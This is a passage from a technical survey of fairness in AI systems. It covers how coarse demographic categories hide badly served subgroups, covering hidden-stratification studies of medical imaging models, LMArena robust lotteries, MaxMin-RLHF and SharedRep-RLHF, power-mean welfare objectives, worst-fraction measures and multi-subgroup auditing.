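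All the records come from one hospital, so they can't show that Brazilian patients fare badly elsewhere. The results also measure prediction accuracy, which is only a rough guide to welfare because a missed emergency usually harms a patient more than a false alarm.

The researchers in this study trained their models to predict well overall, with no extra weight for any racial group, and did not use an inequality-averse objective. Their results show that such an objective would have missed large differences if it had been applied to coarse categories. They do not show that this has happened in practice or that a developer has exploited the categories.

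### Groups that no form records

Even the most detailed registration form can divide patients only by attributes that somebody thought to ask about, so researchers have tried to use algorithms to find the badly served groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, did this for two models, one trained to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and the other to detect cancer in images of skin lesions.

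The researchers first use a general-purpose vision model to convert each image into a list of numbers that describe its appearance. They then add the diagnostic model's prediction for the image. Finally, a clustering algorithm sorts the images into 15 groups with similar descriptions and predictions. The algorithm uses neither the correct diagnoses nor any information about the patients.

To check that the method could find real groups, the researchers added two artificial marks to some X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright lines, and made each more common in images of diseased patients. A model trained on these images relied on the marks. An analyst who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the resulting gap in accuracy. Without information about either mark, the clustering algorithm found groups on which the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on the groups defined by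 the marks.

On ordinary X-rays, accuracy was around 90% in most clusters, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Grouping the images by recorded attributes, such as sex or age, revealed no group with accuracy that low. Among the skin images, the model classified only 5% of one cluster of 738 images correctly. Since 721 of those lesions were benign, nearly all the errors were false alarms. The cluster held about 1% of the test images, so classifying all of it correctly would have raised overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

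The X-ray clusters did not correspond closely to patients' sex, age or ethnicity. The skin clusters matched visible features such as lesion size and colour.

### What the clusters turned out to be

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) examined the X-ray clusters in more detail in a follow-up study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used 22,281 test images from a collection with unusually rich records. Each row below gives the lowest and highest results among the groups. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged-heart images that the model correctly flags.

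| How the images were grouped | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex, age or race | 0.83–0.91 | 0.43–0.60 | 0.83–0.88 |
| By any recorded attribute | 0.80–0.94 | 0.39–0.60 | 0.82–0.88 |
| By algorithm | 0.61–0.92 | 0.10–0.98 | 0.67–0.89 |

After correction for multiple tests, accuracy in 11 of the 15 clusters and 8 of 17 groups based on records differed significantly from accuracy in the rest of the data.

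The researchers then looked for recorded attributes that were unusually common in each cluster. The strongest associations were with how the image had been taken. Front and side views almost always fell into separate clusters, as did front views taken with the X-rays passing through the body in opposite directions. Tubes and other support devices were common in several clusters, and pacemakers were common in one of the least accurate clusters. Some clusters were also linked to patients' characteristics. In one that contained many men with a high body mass index, sensitivity was 0.10, with a margin of error about as large.

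The records could not fully explain the clusters. Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown", and two clusters with similar profiles differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity.

Some of the most extreme figures are partly a product of the method. The algorithm uses the diagnostic model's predictions, so it can group together images that the model has labelled positive. In any such cluster, the model will detect nearly everyone who has the condition and wrongly flag nearly everyone who doesn't. This happened in the least accurate cluster, where sensitivity was 0.98 but the model correctly cleared only 2% of the images without an enlarged heart. The cluster's accuracy of 0.61 matches the share of its images that showed an enlarged heart. A doctor would want to know that about four in ten of these positive predictions were wrong, but the researchers found nothing else that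 the images had in common. This was also the only cluster whose area under the ROC curve differed significantly from that of the rest.

The clusters also depend on the vision model. When the researchers used one trained on biomedical images and text, the range of accuracy was similar, but four clusters had links to lung disease, where none had before. A new cluster of older patients also appeared, with a sensitivity of 0.17. Even when an algorithm does the grouping, a person still chooses its inputs, which affects which patients stand out.

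If a developer had applied a max-min objective to the published sensitivity figures by race, White patients would have had priority, at 0.43, compared with 0.48 for Asian patients and 0.60 for Black patients. With accuracy instead, Black patients would have come first, at 0.83, compared with 0.86 for Asian patients and 0.87 for White patients. Because both versions group patients by race, neither would have given special priority to men with a high body mass index or to patients with pacemakers.

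Bissoto and colleagues ran one experiment with an inequality-averse objective. They retrained the model with group distributionally robust optimisation, the worst-group method that Alloula and colleagues had tested, using labels that marked which images belonged to the cluster with many pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates on images with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% for patients with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a few diagnoses could account for the gain. The experiment also separated the hidden group from the rest, and did not test the same objective with merged categories for comparison.

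## How coarse categories enter AI evaluation and training

The clustering algorithm in the X-ray studies could search for badly served patients because it had the images. Most people who evaluate AI systems have only the labels that came with their data. A website, clinic or employer decides what to ask people, and researchers later decide which answers to keep and which to score. Any of these decisions can put people whom a system serves differently into one category, usually for reasons unrelated to hiding them.

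### The labels that happen to exist

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people type a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes are anonymous and come with no demographic information, so when Khalaf, Wang and colleagues compared groups of voters for *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, they could group them only by the language of the prompt. Everyone who writes in English therefore belongs to the same group, including both a nurse in Manila and a banker in London.

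HUMAINE, the other vote dataset they used, also records each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. They chose ethnicity for their main analysis, but age would have been just as reasonable, given the age differences that Petrova and colleagues found.

Healthcare researchers have more information about people but tend to use the same few attributes. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024 and counts the attributes each used to define groups.

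| Attribute | Studies using it, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 |
| Age | 26 |
| Region or nationality | 7 |
| Type of insurance | 6 |
| Income | 5 |
| Education | 5 |
| Disability | 0 |
| Limited English | 0 |

The table shows which attributes researchers used but not how finely they divided them, so a study that compared two racial categories counts the same as one that compared ten.

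Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three prediction tools under consideration at Stanford Health Care. From the interviews came a list of 11 groups that a tool might serve badly. They included dialysis patients, whose test results fluctuate, and patients with limited English, who may struggle with discharge instructions. Most of these are informed guesses, because nobody measured how well the tools worked for these groups. But the review also describes a test of a breast-cancer screening system cleared by US regulators. The system performed evenly by race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some groups defined by features of the image or the disease.

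### Categories taken from the law

In 65 of the 73 healthcare studies, researchers defined groups by characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects. No study used disability, which is also protected, and Mahamadou and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may explain why.

The law seems to influence which attributes researchers choose more than how they divide each one. The review cites an analysis of 60 papers from a leading conference on algorithmic fairness, which found 14 ways of classifying people by race, none matching US Census standards. Researchers often used whatever categories their data contained, or needed two groups because their method could handle no more. Either constraint can lead them to divide people into White and non-White, which puts every minority in one category.

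New York City's rule on hiring algorithms, by contrast, takes its categories from an official list. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the rule that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023, the auditor finds the share of applicants that the tool selects in each category and divides it by the highest share for any category. Auditors calculate this *impact ratio* by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

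The racial categories come from the form larger US employers use to report workforce data to the federal government. Its "Asian" category covers people with origins in the Far East, Southeast Asia and the Indian subcontinent. A similarly broad category hid differences between patients in the Boston emergency department.

Suppose a tool selects 50% of applicants in the most-selected category. The Asian category contains two groups. The tool selects 50% of the larger group, which makes up four-fifths of the category, and 20% of the smaller one. The category's selection rate is therefore 44%, and its impact ratio is 44/50, or 0.88. The city sets no minimum ratio, but under a federal guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. The Asian category is above that threshold, although the smaller group's own ratio would be 0.40.

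### Groups too small to score

The New York rule lets an auditor exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

Combinations of race and sex are the most likely to fall below 2%. If Native American applicants are 3% of the total and half of them are women, the auditor must report a ratio for the whole category but may omit the separate ratios for men and women. Even so, the rule requires some figures for these small categories, while it requires none for a national group within the Asian category.

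Researchers who compare language models often drop small groups. Khalaf and colleagues started with an LMArena release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models. They kept 23 of the models, so that each pair would have enough votes, and only the four most common prompt languages. This left 37,109 votes: 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. Their political analysis of the HUMAINE dataset covers Democrats, Republicans, independents and supporters of Britain's Labour Party, but no British Conservatives. In a third dataset, Search Arena, they removed votes whose group label was missing or had more than one value.

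### From one winning model to a mixture

A leaderboard normally reduces all these votes to a single ranking. Khalaf and colleagues instead look for a *lottery*, a rule that picks a model at random with fixed probabilities. A *maximal lottery* sets the probabilities so that no rival model can beat it on average in the pooled votes. A *robust lottery* considers each group's votes separately and makes the lowest win rate, across all groups and all rivals, as high as possible. This is a max-min objective with win rates in place of welfare. (A setting between 0 and 1 moves gradually from the pooled version to the full worst-group version.)

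They illustrate the problem with three models, A, B and C. English speakers prefer A to both B and C, and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers also prefer A to B and B to C by 80% to 20%, but they prefer C to A by the same margin. If most votes are in English, the maximal lottery always picks A, which wins only 20% of Spanish votes against C.

The robust lottery for this example picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Its two lowest win rates are then equal:

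- against C among Spanish speakers: 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%
- against A among English speakers: 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 20% = 40%

The worst result rises from 20% to 40%, but English speakers are worse off because they now get their second-favourite model a third of the time.

On the real LMArena votes, the maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread its choices over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The researchers calculated the lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. As they moved from the pooled version towards the worst-group version, the win rate rose for the worst-served language group and fell modestly for the best-served groups. The pattern was similar for ethnic groups in HUMAINE. The robust lottery's results were also more stable on LMArena, where the gap between training and test win rates shrank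 from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

### How much the languages disagree

To show why the groups need separate treatment, Khalaf and colleagues calculated a *reversal rate* for each pair of models. This is the probability that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, prefer different models. The rate was between 42% and 47% for the five most disputed pairs on LMArena.

| Models | Prefer the first model (comparisons) | Prefer the second model (comparisons) | Reversal rate |
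|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4 | Polish (17), Russian (10), Chinese (5) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 | Polish (13), Russian (13), Chinese (8) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Polish (30), Chinese (19), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Polish (28), Russian (11), Chinese (10) | 41.9% |
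| Qwen3 30B and Sonnet 3.7 | Polish (20), Chinese (10) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

Each of these rates equals twice the product of the two sides' shares of the comparisons. For the first pair, English has 54 of the 86 comparisons, or 63%, and 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 is about 0.47. The rate can never exceed 50%. It depends only on which side each language is on and how many votes it has, so a language that prefers a model by 51% to 49% counts the same as one with the same number of votes that prefers it by 90% to 10%.

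The smaller languages also have very few votes for each pair. With five comparisons in Chinese, one person's vote can decide which model wins in that language. If two models were equally good in every language, the three smaller groups would all disagree with the English group about one time in eight by chance, and 23 models make 253 pairs. Some of the most disputed pairs may therefore be the result of chance. The improvement on the test votes is better evidence that the language groups really differ, because chance differences in the training votes would not have helped there.

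### Where the guarantee stops

The robust lottery protects the average voter in each language. If it wins 40% of Spanish votes against C, it could be winning 50% of votes among four-fifths of Spanish speakers and none among the rest, who might be speakers of one regional variety.

Let g be the win rate guaranteed to a language group, and suppose a subgroup casts a share s of the group's votes. Even if the lottery won every vote from the rest of the group, its win rate in the subgroup would have to be at least

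(g − (1 − s)) / s.

This is above zero only if s is greater than 1 − g. But g can't exceed 50%, because a rival who used the same lottery would tie with it. So a subgroup that casts half of a language's votes or fewer gets no guarantee.

The same would happen if an evaluator merged the three smaller languages into a "non-English" group. Polish would have 44% of the group's votes, Russian 32% and Chinese 23%, so the method would guarantee nothing to any of them. Merging could still raise the reported guarantee. Khalaf and colleagues prove that allowing for more possible mixes of voters never raises the guaranteed win rate, so splitting a group can only lower it or leave it unchanged. An evaluator who wants a high number therefore has an incentive to merge groups, as with a power mean.

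### Matching a country

Some evaluators check whether a model's answers to survey questions match those of a whole country. In their October 2026 survey of pluralistic alignment, the study of how AI systems should reflect disagreement between people, Wu and Bodhwani class this as one of several distinct aims. Among the works they reviewed, they count ten cases in which researchers tried to match the spread of answers in countries or regions, and five in which the target was a subgroup. (One paper can count more than once.)

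A small group has little influence on a country's average. If a minority makes up 10% of a country and 80% of its members support a policy, compared with 40% of everyone else, national support is 44%. A model that predicts 20% support in the minority and is right about the majority misjudges the minority by 60 percentage points but the country by only 6. If the model also overestimates support in the majority slightly, at 46.7%, its national figure is the correct 44%.

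Wu and Bodhwani's example, in which a model reverses the answers of two equal groups, is also hypothetical, and they do not identify a model that fails in this way. Researchers have studied subgroups. The survey also counts nine cases in which they tested whether a model could answer faithfully as a member of a specified subgroup, compared with seven for countries and regions.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Categories matter more in training than in evaluation, because merging groups can affect what the system learns to do as well as how an evaluator scores it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the single reward model in ordinary RLHF learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. It also proves a minimum distance between this pooled reward model and the one that would suit a given group. This minimum grows as the group's preferences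 become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks.

In one experiment, a majority preferred positive film reviews and a minority preferred short ones. A small language model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews that did not reflect the minority's preference for short ones.

MaxMin-RLHF changes the training in two stages:

1. **Learn a reward model for each group.** Nobody labels the groups in advance. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation starts with several rough reward models and assigns people to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the people assigned to it and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
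2. **Train for the lowest group.** At each round, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score. It then adjusts the language model to raise that score.

In symbols, the second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups u of [average reward r_u under π − β × (distance of π from the original model)].

The last term stops the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, and β sets how strongly.

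The algorithm learns who belongs to which group, but the designer still chooses how many groups there are and whose feedback to collect. A registration form that merges Y with Z makes no difference as long as the algorithm groups people only by their choices. However, if the designer sets too few groups, such as two for three kinds of preference, the algorithm has to put different kinds together. It tends to join people who choose alike, which is better than joining them at random. But it counts every comparison equally, so it may use an extra group to capture a mild disagreement among many people and leave a small, very different group merged with a larger one.

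Suppose the method does merge Y and Z, with four people from Y for every one from Z. Given two answers, 90% of Y prefer the first, but only 10% of Z do. In the pooled data, 74% prefer the first answer, so the group's reward model scores it higher. If this group has the lowest reward, the method will push the language model towards the first answer and make things worse for most of Z. Besides losing priority inside the category, Z is then represented by a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences for it. If the designer asks for only one group, there is only one reward model to take the minimum over, so the method becomes ordinary RLHF.

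### SharedRep-RLHF

A separate reward model for each group works poorly when a group supplies little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that the two groups fared roughly equally under MaxMin-RLHF only once the minority reached about 20%.

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective of MaxMin-RLHF but changes how the reward models learn. Groups often share preferences, such as a preference for correct answers, so the method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's data and gives each group its own weights on them. In the paper's analysis, the error in a group's reward model depends on the size of the whole dataset, whereas under MaxMin-RLHF it depends on the size of the group's own data. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the error bound under MaxMin-RLHF is about ten times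 as wide, ignoring constants.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also liked them short. For the maths problems, the majority wanted brief answers, the minority wanted detailed step-by-step explanations, and both groups cared somewhat about correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

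| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better for the minority than separate reward models at every minority size in the reviews task, and in the maths task when the minority was 10% or less. Separate reward models did better for larger minorities in the maths task, perhaps because those groups had enough data of their own and sharing made their distinctive preferences harder to learn. Training on the true preferences would have given the minority about 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths, and both methods fell well short of that.

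The researchers generated the preferences in these tests from formulas they wrote for what each group liked, without involving any real minority. The results therefore show how the methods perform with scarce data, but provide little evidence about whether real groups have enough in common for the approach to work.

The method normally uses group labels already in the data, although Mukherjee and colleagues note that a designer could use the MaxMin-RLHF clustering instead. With existing labels, groups merged on the form are also merged in training. If Y and Z share a label, they get one set of weights, which mostly reflects Y. The shared traits may include something that only Z cares about, but Z has no weights of its own to give that trait priority. The method does remove one common reason for merging, since a designer who worries that Z has too little data can keep it separate and still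 learn from everyone else.

### Welfare floors for groups

A designer can also protect groups by setting a floor below which their welfare must not fall. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show how to maximise total welfare subject to such floors for individuals or groups. They measure welfare relative to a system that chooses at random, so a floor of zero means nobody should be worse off than under random choice.

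For a group, the floor applies to the weighted average of its members' preferences. Suppose a group has four people from Y for every one from Z, and a system gives each person in Y a gain of 0.3 and each person in Z a loss of 1.0. The average is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.04, which satisfies a floor of zero even though everyone in Z would be better off with a coin toss. Separate floors for Y and Z would rule this system out.

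The designer draws the groups and sets the floors, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this concentrates power in whoever does it.

### Phone calls to expectant and new mothers

In the Indian health programme that Kim and colleagues used as a test case, the categories affect which women get a call from a health worker. The programme, run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, sends weekly voice messages about maternal and child health. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens for more than 30 seconds. Health workers call some of the women to encourage them to listen.

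By default, the policy earns a reward of 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for each other woman. It calls the women whose calls are expected to raise future reward the most. To give some women priority, the programme can increase the reward for engaging them. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) describes the method Kim and colleagues used to do this. A health worker writes a request such as "prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model turns the request into several candidate reward functions, and a simulation scores how well each function serves each part of the request. A power mean then combines these scores to choose one function. Kim and colleagues generated 200 reward functions this way for a sample of 2,100 women, trained a policy on each, and selected their portfolios from the results.

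The health worker therefore decides which groups the objective considers, but can choose only from groups in the records. Verma and colleagues could use income, education and age. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), a study of the same programme, lists five brackets for age, eight for income and seven for education. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (2024), another study of the programme, reports that the lowest education bracket is for women who cannot read and the next is for those who completed one to five years of school.

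Suppose a call raises the chance of engagement by 0.1 for a woman who cannot read and by 0.3 for a woman with some primary schooling. With separate education brackets, a health worker could multiply the first woman's reward by four. Ignoring later weeks, a call to her would then be worth 0.4 and a call to the other woman 0.3, so she would come first. If the records merged the two brackets, any multiplier would apply to both women, and the woman with some schooling would come first no matter how large the multiplier was.

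The programme already merges groups in this way for another purpose. According to *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024), ARMMAN gives each woman a risk score, adding one point each for education below a threshold, income below a threshold and not owning a phone. A score of 1 can therefore mean little education, low income or no phone, and it doesn't show how far below a threshold a woman is. ARMMAN has found that the scores correlate strongly with later health outcomes, so they are useful for finding women at risk, even though they give little information about why those women are at risk.

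Merging neighbouring brackets may not always matter. For requests to prioritise women with "low" income or education, Verma and colleagues normally measured the effect on the lowest bracket. When they counted the lowest two or three brackets instead, their comparison of methods gave similar results. However, they changed only the scoring and did not retrain the policies on merged data.

Unrecorded attributes are a more serious limit. Verma and colleagues found that giving priority to low-income women could reduce engagement among highly educated women, who were not part of the request. Adding a request to leave the distribution across the other attributes unchanged cut their measure of unintended change from 0.32 to 0.10, and the priority groups gained at least as much as before. But the programme's data do not include caste or religion, so a health worker can't request the same protection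 for a caste or religious minority, and the simulation would not show whether one had lost out.

### Has anyone merged groups on purpose?

There appears to be no documented case of a developer merging groups to hide that its system served one of them badly. Manipulation of other parts of an evaluation is better documented. For example, Fleisig and colleagues showed that people can raise a model's leaderboard rank by adding prompts in a language that suits it, which changes the mix of votes but not the categories.

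The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that deliberate merging doesn't happen. An outsider would need at least the finer records from before a deliberate merge to detect it. Nobody can make this check where the finer labels never existed, as with LMArena voters who share a language.

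## Objectives and audits that merging cannot fool

An evaluator can protect Z without knowing whether anyone merged it on purpose. Some objectives give the same score no matter how the records group people, and some audits check many overlapping subgroups. Both need finer data than a category average.

### The same power mean inside and out

Merging hides low welfare because the objective uses a plain average within each category and a power mean with a lower p between categories. Using the same power mean within and between categories fixes this directly. At p = −1, the evaluator then enters 0.50 for Y and Z together instead of 0.68. Economists, following Anthony Atkinson, call this figure the *equally distributed equivalent*, because the category would contribute as much to the score if everyone in it had welfare of 0.50 as it does with Y at 0.80 and Z at 0.20.

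To see why the partition stops mattering, let a category's weight W be the sum of its subgroups' weights. By definition, its equally distributed equivalent e satisfies

W × eᵖ = Σ wᵢuᵢᵖ,

where the sum runs over the subgroups in the category. The objective adds up W × eᵖ for all the categories, which gives the sum of wᵢuᵢᵖ over every subgroup in the population. Moving a subgroup to another category only moves its term to another part of the sum. (At p = 0 the same argument works with logarithms. Under max-min, each category's figure is its lowest subgroup, and the lowest of those is the lowest overall.)

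For the running example at p = −1, the results are:

| Merge | Plain average of the merged category | Total | Power mean of the merged category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X with Y | 0.744 | 0.585 | 0.741 | 0.583 |
| X with Z | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.494 | 0.583 |
| Y with Z | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| All three | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

We can also see this by cutting the population into ten equal parts, five at 0.7, four at 0.8 and one at 0.2. Every partition groups the same ten parts differently. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) uses a similar method in a proof, splitting each type of person into identical subtypes until all the subtypes are the same size.

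The repair also works when the evaluator scores by region and Z makes up a tenth of every region. Each region's score and the total are then 0.583 instead of 0.69.

Z gets its priority back too. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) derives how much the score M rises when a group's welfare rises slightly. The derivative works out as

wᵢ × (M/uᵢ)^(1−p).

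At p = −1, this is 0.1 × (0.583/0.2)² ≈ 0.85 for Z and 0.35 for X, although X has five times as many people. The formula depends only on the group's weight, its welfare and the total score, and none of these now changes with the partition. The policy that raises Z to 0.50 therefore scores higher again, at 0.680 compared with 0.583.

Another advantage is that local and overall scores agree. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls this *subgroup consistency*, which roughly means that if one subgroup's figure rises and no other falls, the overall figure should rise too. Mixing two kinds of average breaks this rule. Suppose a local office is responsible for Y and Z and scores itself at p = −1, while headquarters uses the office's plain average. If Y rises to 0.83 and Z falls to 0.10, the office's own score drops from 0.50 to 0.34, but the headquarters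 score rises.

### What the repair needs

The evaluator needs welfare data below the category level. If the records contain only the category's mean of 0.68, the power mean of Y and Z could be anything up to 0.68. If the evaluator also knows the variance, the approximation derived earlier puts the category at about 0.595. This lowers the total from 0.690 to 0.643, less than halfway to the true 0.583.

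The score also depends on how finely welfare was measured, even though it doesn't depend on how the measured groups are then merged. As in the earlier example of X's two halves, evaluators whose records differ in detail will still get different scores for the same system.

A merged category's weight must also equal the sum of its members' weights. Under equal weights, X, Y and Z each count for a third and the score is 0.391. To keep that score after merging two of them, the evaluator must give the merged category two-thirds of the weight. If every category on the new list counts the same, packing a worse-off subgroup into a broad category still hides its low welfare, whatever average the evaluator uses within the category.

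An evaluator could avoid having to choose subgroups by applying the power mean to individual people, but at low values of p the score is very sensitive to errors near zero. If a fault in the records gives 1% of people, drawn evenly from all three subgroups, a welfare of 0.01, the score at p = −1 falls from 0.583 to 0.371. Cousins noted in 2021 that estimates of some welfare functions, including the geometric mean, are unstable for this kind of reason. He proposed measuring harm instead, using *malfare*, a power mean of losses with p at or above 1, so that large losses count more.

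If loss is one minus welfare, the malfare of X, Y and Z at p = 2 is 0.354, and the same faulty records raise it only to 0.365. As before, the partition doesn't affect the result, provided the evaluator also uses p = 2 inside categories. This measure is more stable but gives Z less priority. A small gain per person in Z counts about 2.7 times as much as the same gain in X, compared with 12.25 times under the power mean of welfare at p = −1.

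Some people also object on moral grounds to making the partition irrelevant. They think inequality between races is worse than equal-sized inequality within a race, and would choose a lower p between categories than within them. That view is reasonable, but applying it requires a partition of people into races, so merging can still change the score.

### The worst-off fraction, whoever they are

An evaluator with a welfare figure for each person can do without categories altogether, by sorting everyone from worst off to best off and averaging the bottom 10%, or some other fraction. In the running example, the results depend on the fraction as follows:

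| Fraction | Who is in it | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | Z | 0.20 |
| Worst 20% | Z and a fifth of X | 0.45 |
| Worst 50% | Z and four-fifths of X | 0.60 |
| Everyone | X, Y and Z | 0.69 |

Sorting uses only people's welfare, so it makes no difference whether a form puts Z with Y, with X or in "other". The evaluator doesn't need to know that Z exists. The bottom fraction contains the people with the lowest welfare, so no group of that size or larger can have a lower average. If the worst-off 10% average 0.2, then no group that makes up a tenth or more of the population averages less than 0.2.

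Groups smaller than the worst-off fraction get much less protection. The objective takes a plain average within that fraction, so it can hide a small group's low welfare just as a broad category can. The worst 20% average 0.45 with X, Y and Z, but they would also average 0.45 if a tenth of the population were at 0 and everyone else at 0.9. Choosing a smaller fraction reduces this problem but makes the result more sensitive to errors in the data.

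The measure comes from finance, where it is called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), and AI researchers have adapted it to RLHF. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's possible responses to each prompt. This protects users against an unlucky response, but it isn't designed to protect people whom the model serves badly overall. If every response to a Maltese prompt is mediocre, the worst tenth are about as good as the rest, and the calculation doesn't compare them with the responses that English speakers get.

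The quality of the data on each person limits how well the idea can be applied to individuals. The lowest ratings in a dataset are disproportionately those with large negative errors. Suppose everyone's true welfare is 0.6, and each person gives one rating with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.2. The worst 10% of ratings will average about 0.25, although nobody is badly off, and a developer who trains on that figure will be training on measurement error. Averaging 25 independent ratings per person would raise the figure to about 0.53, but few evaluators have that many. Many have only votes, which record a person's preference between two answers but not how good either answer was.

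Outliers cause a different problem, because collecting more data does not remove them. Suppose 2% of people give every answer the lowest possible rating, out of protest or carelessness. If the objective uses only the worst 1% of ratings, all of them come from those people, so it stays at its minimum whatever the developer does, and Z gets no priority. If it uses the worst 10%, those people make up a fifth of that group. An evaluator could remove such ratings before sorting, but this would also remove the identical ratings of people whom the system really does fail every time.

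### Auditing very many subgroups at once

Noise is less of a problem for averages over large groups. Kearns and colleagues therefore keep groups but check an enormous number of them, including combinations such as black women that separate reports by race and by sex would miss. They require the measure described earlier, a gap multiplied by the subgroup's share, to stay within a limit γ for every subgroup g in a large collection:

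(share of people in g) × |overall rate − rate in g| ≤ γ.

The rate can be the share of people who get a positive decision. For false positives, both the rates and the subgroup's share count only people for whom the correct answer is "no". The number γ sets how much unfairness the evaluator will accept. At γ = 0.005, the largest permitted gap depends heavily on the subgroup's size:

| Subgroup's share | Largest permitted gap |
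|---|---|
| 50% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |
| 0.5% or less | Any gap |

Kearns and colleagues defend discounting a small group's gap on statistical grounds, since nobody can estimate a rate precisely for a handful of people. But the discount applies even when there is enough data to measure the gap exactly.

The definition also treats advantages and disadvantages alike. In the running example, applying it to welfare gives 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049 for Z and 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.044 for Y, so Y, the best-served subgroup, looks nearly as much of a problem as Z, the worst-served. If the records merge Y with Z, the combined figure is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, which would just pass at γ = 0.005. The audit finds Z only if some recorded attribute, or combination of attributes, separates Z from Y.

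### Why auditing is a prediction problem

Checking subgroups one by one soon becomes impractical. If each combination of 18 yes-or-no attributes defines a protected group, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, groups to check, and each further attribute doubles the number. The data needed grows only roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, so the obstacle is computing time.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to *agnostic learning*, a well-known problem in machine learning. The task is to find a rule, from a fixed class, that predicts a label better than chance even when no rule in the class predicts it perfectly. In the audit, the label is the system's decision, and the rule may use only protected attributes.

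Suppose a system approves half of all applicants but only 30% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. It must then approve 55% of the others. Someone who guesses "rejected" for the subgroup and "approved" for everyone else will be right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Unequal treatment of a sizeable subgroup thus makes decisions partly predictable from membership. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, then the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, are a subgroup whose approval rate differs from the overall rate.

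Auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, which is hard in the worst case even for simple classes of rules, so no fast auditing method is guaranteed to find every violation. But ordinary methods such as regression often learn well in practice, and an auditor can use them to look for subgroups with violations. If regression can't predict the decisions from the protected attributes, that is some evidence of fairness, though a better method might still find a gap.

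### The Learner and the Auditor

To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms. The *Learner* chooses a classifier, and the *Auditor* looks for the subgroup that the classifiers so far treat most unfairly. If the violation exceeds γ, the Learner's objective gains a penalty for it, and the Learner chooses a new classifier. Each player responds to the average of the other's past choices, so the penalties for earlier subgroups still count when the Learner addresses a new one. The final model is a random mixture of all the Learner's classifiers.

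They tested this by predicting which of 1,994 American communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner could use all 122 features, while the Auditor could use 18 protected ones, mostly about race, such as the racial make-up of the population and of the police force, and income by race. These are continuous, so the Auditor formed subgroups by weighting each attribute and taking the communities whose weighted total passed a threshold.

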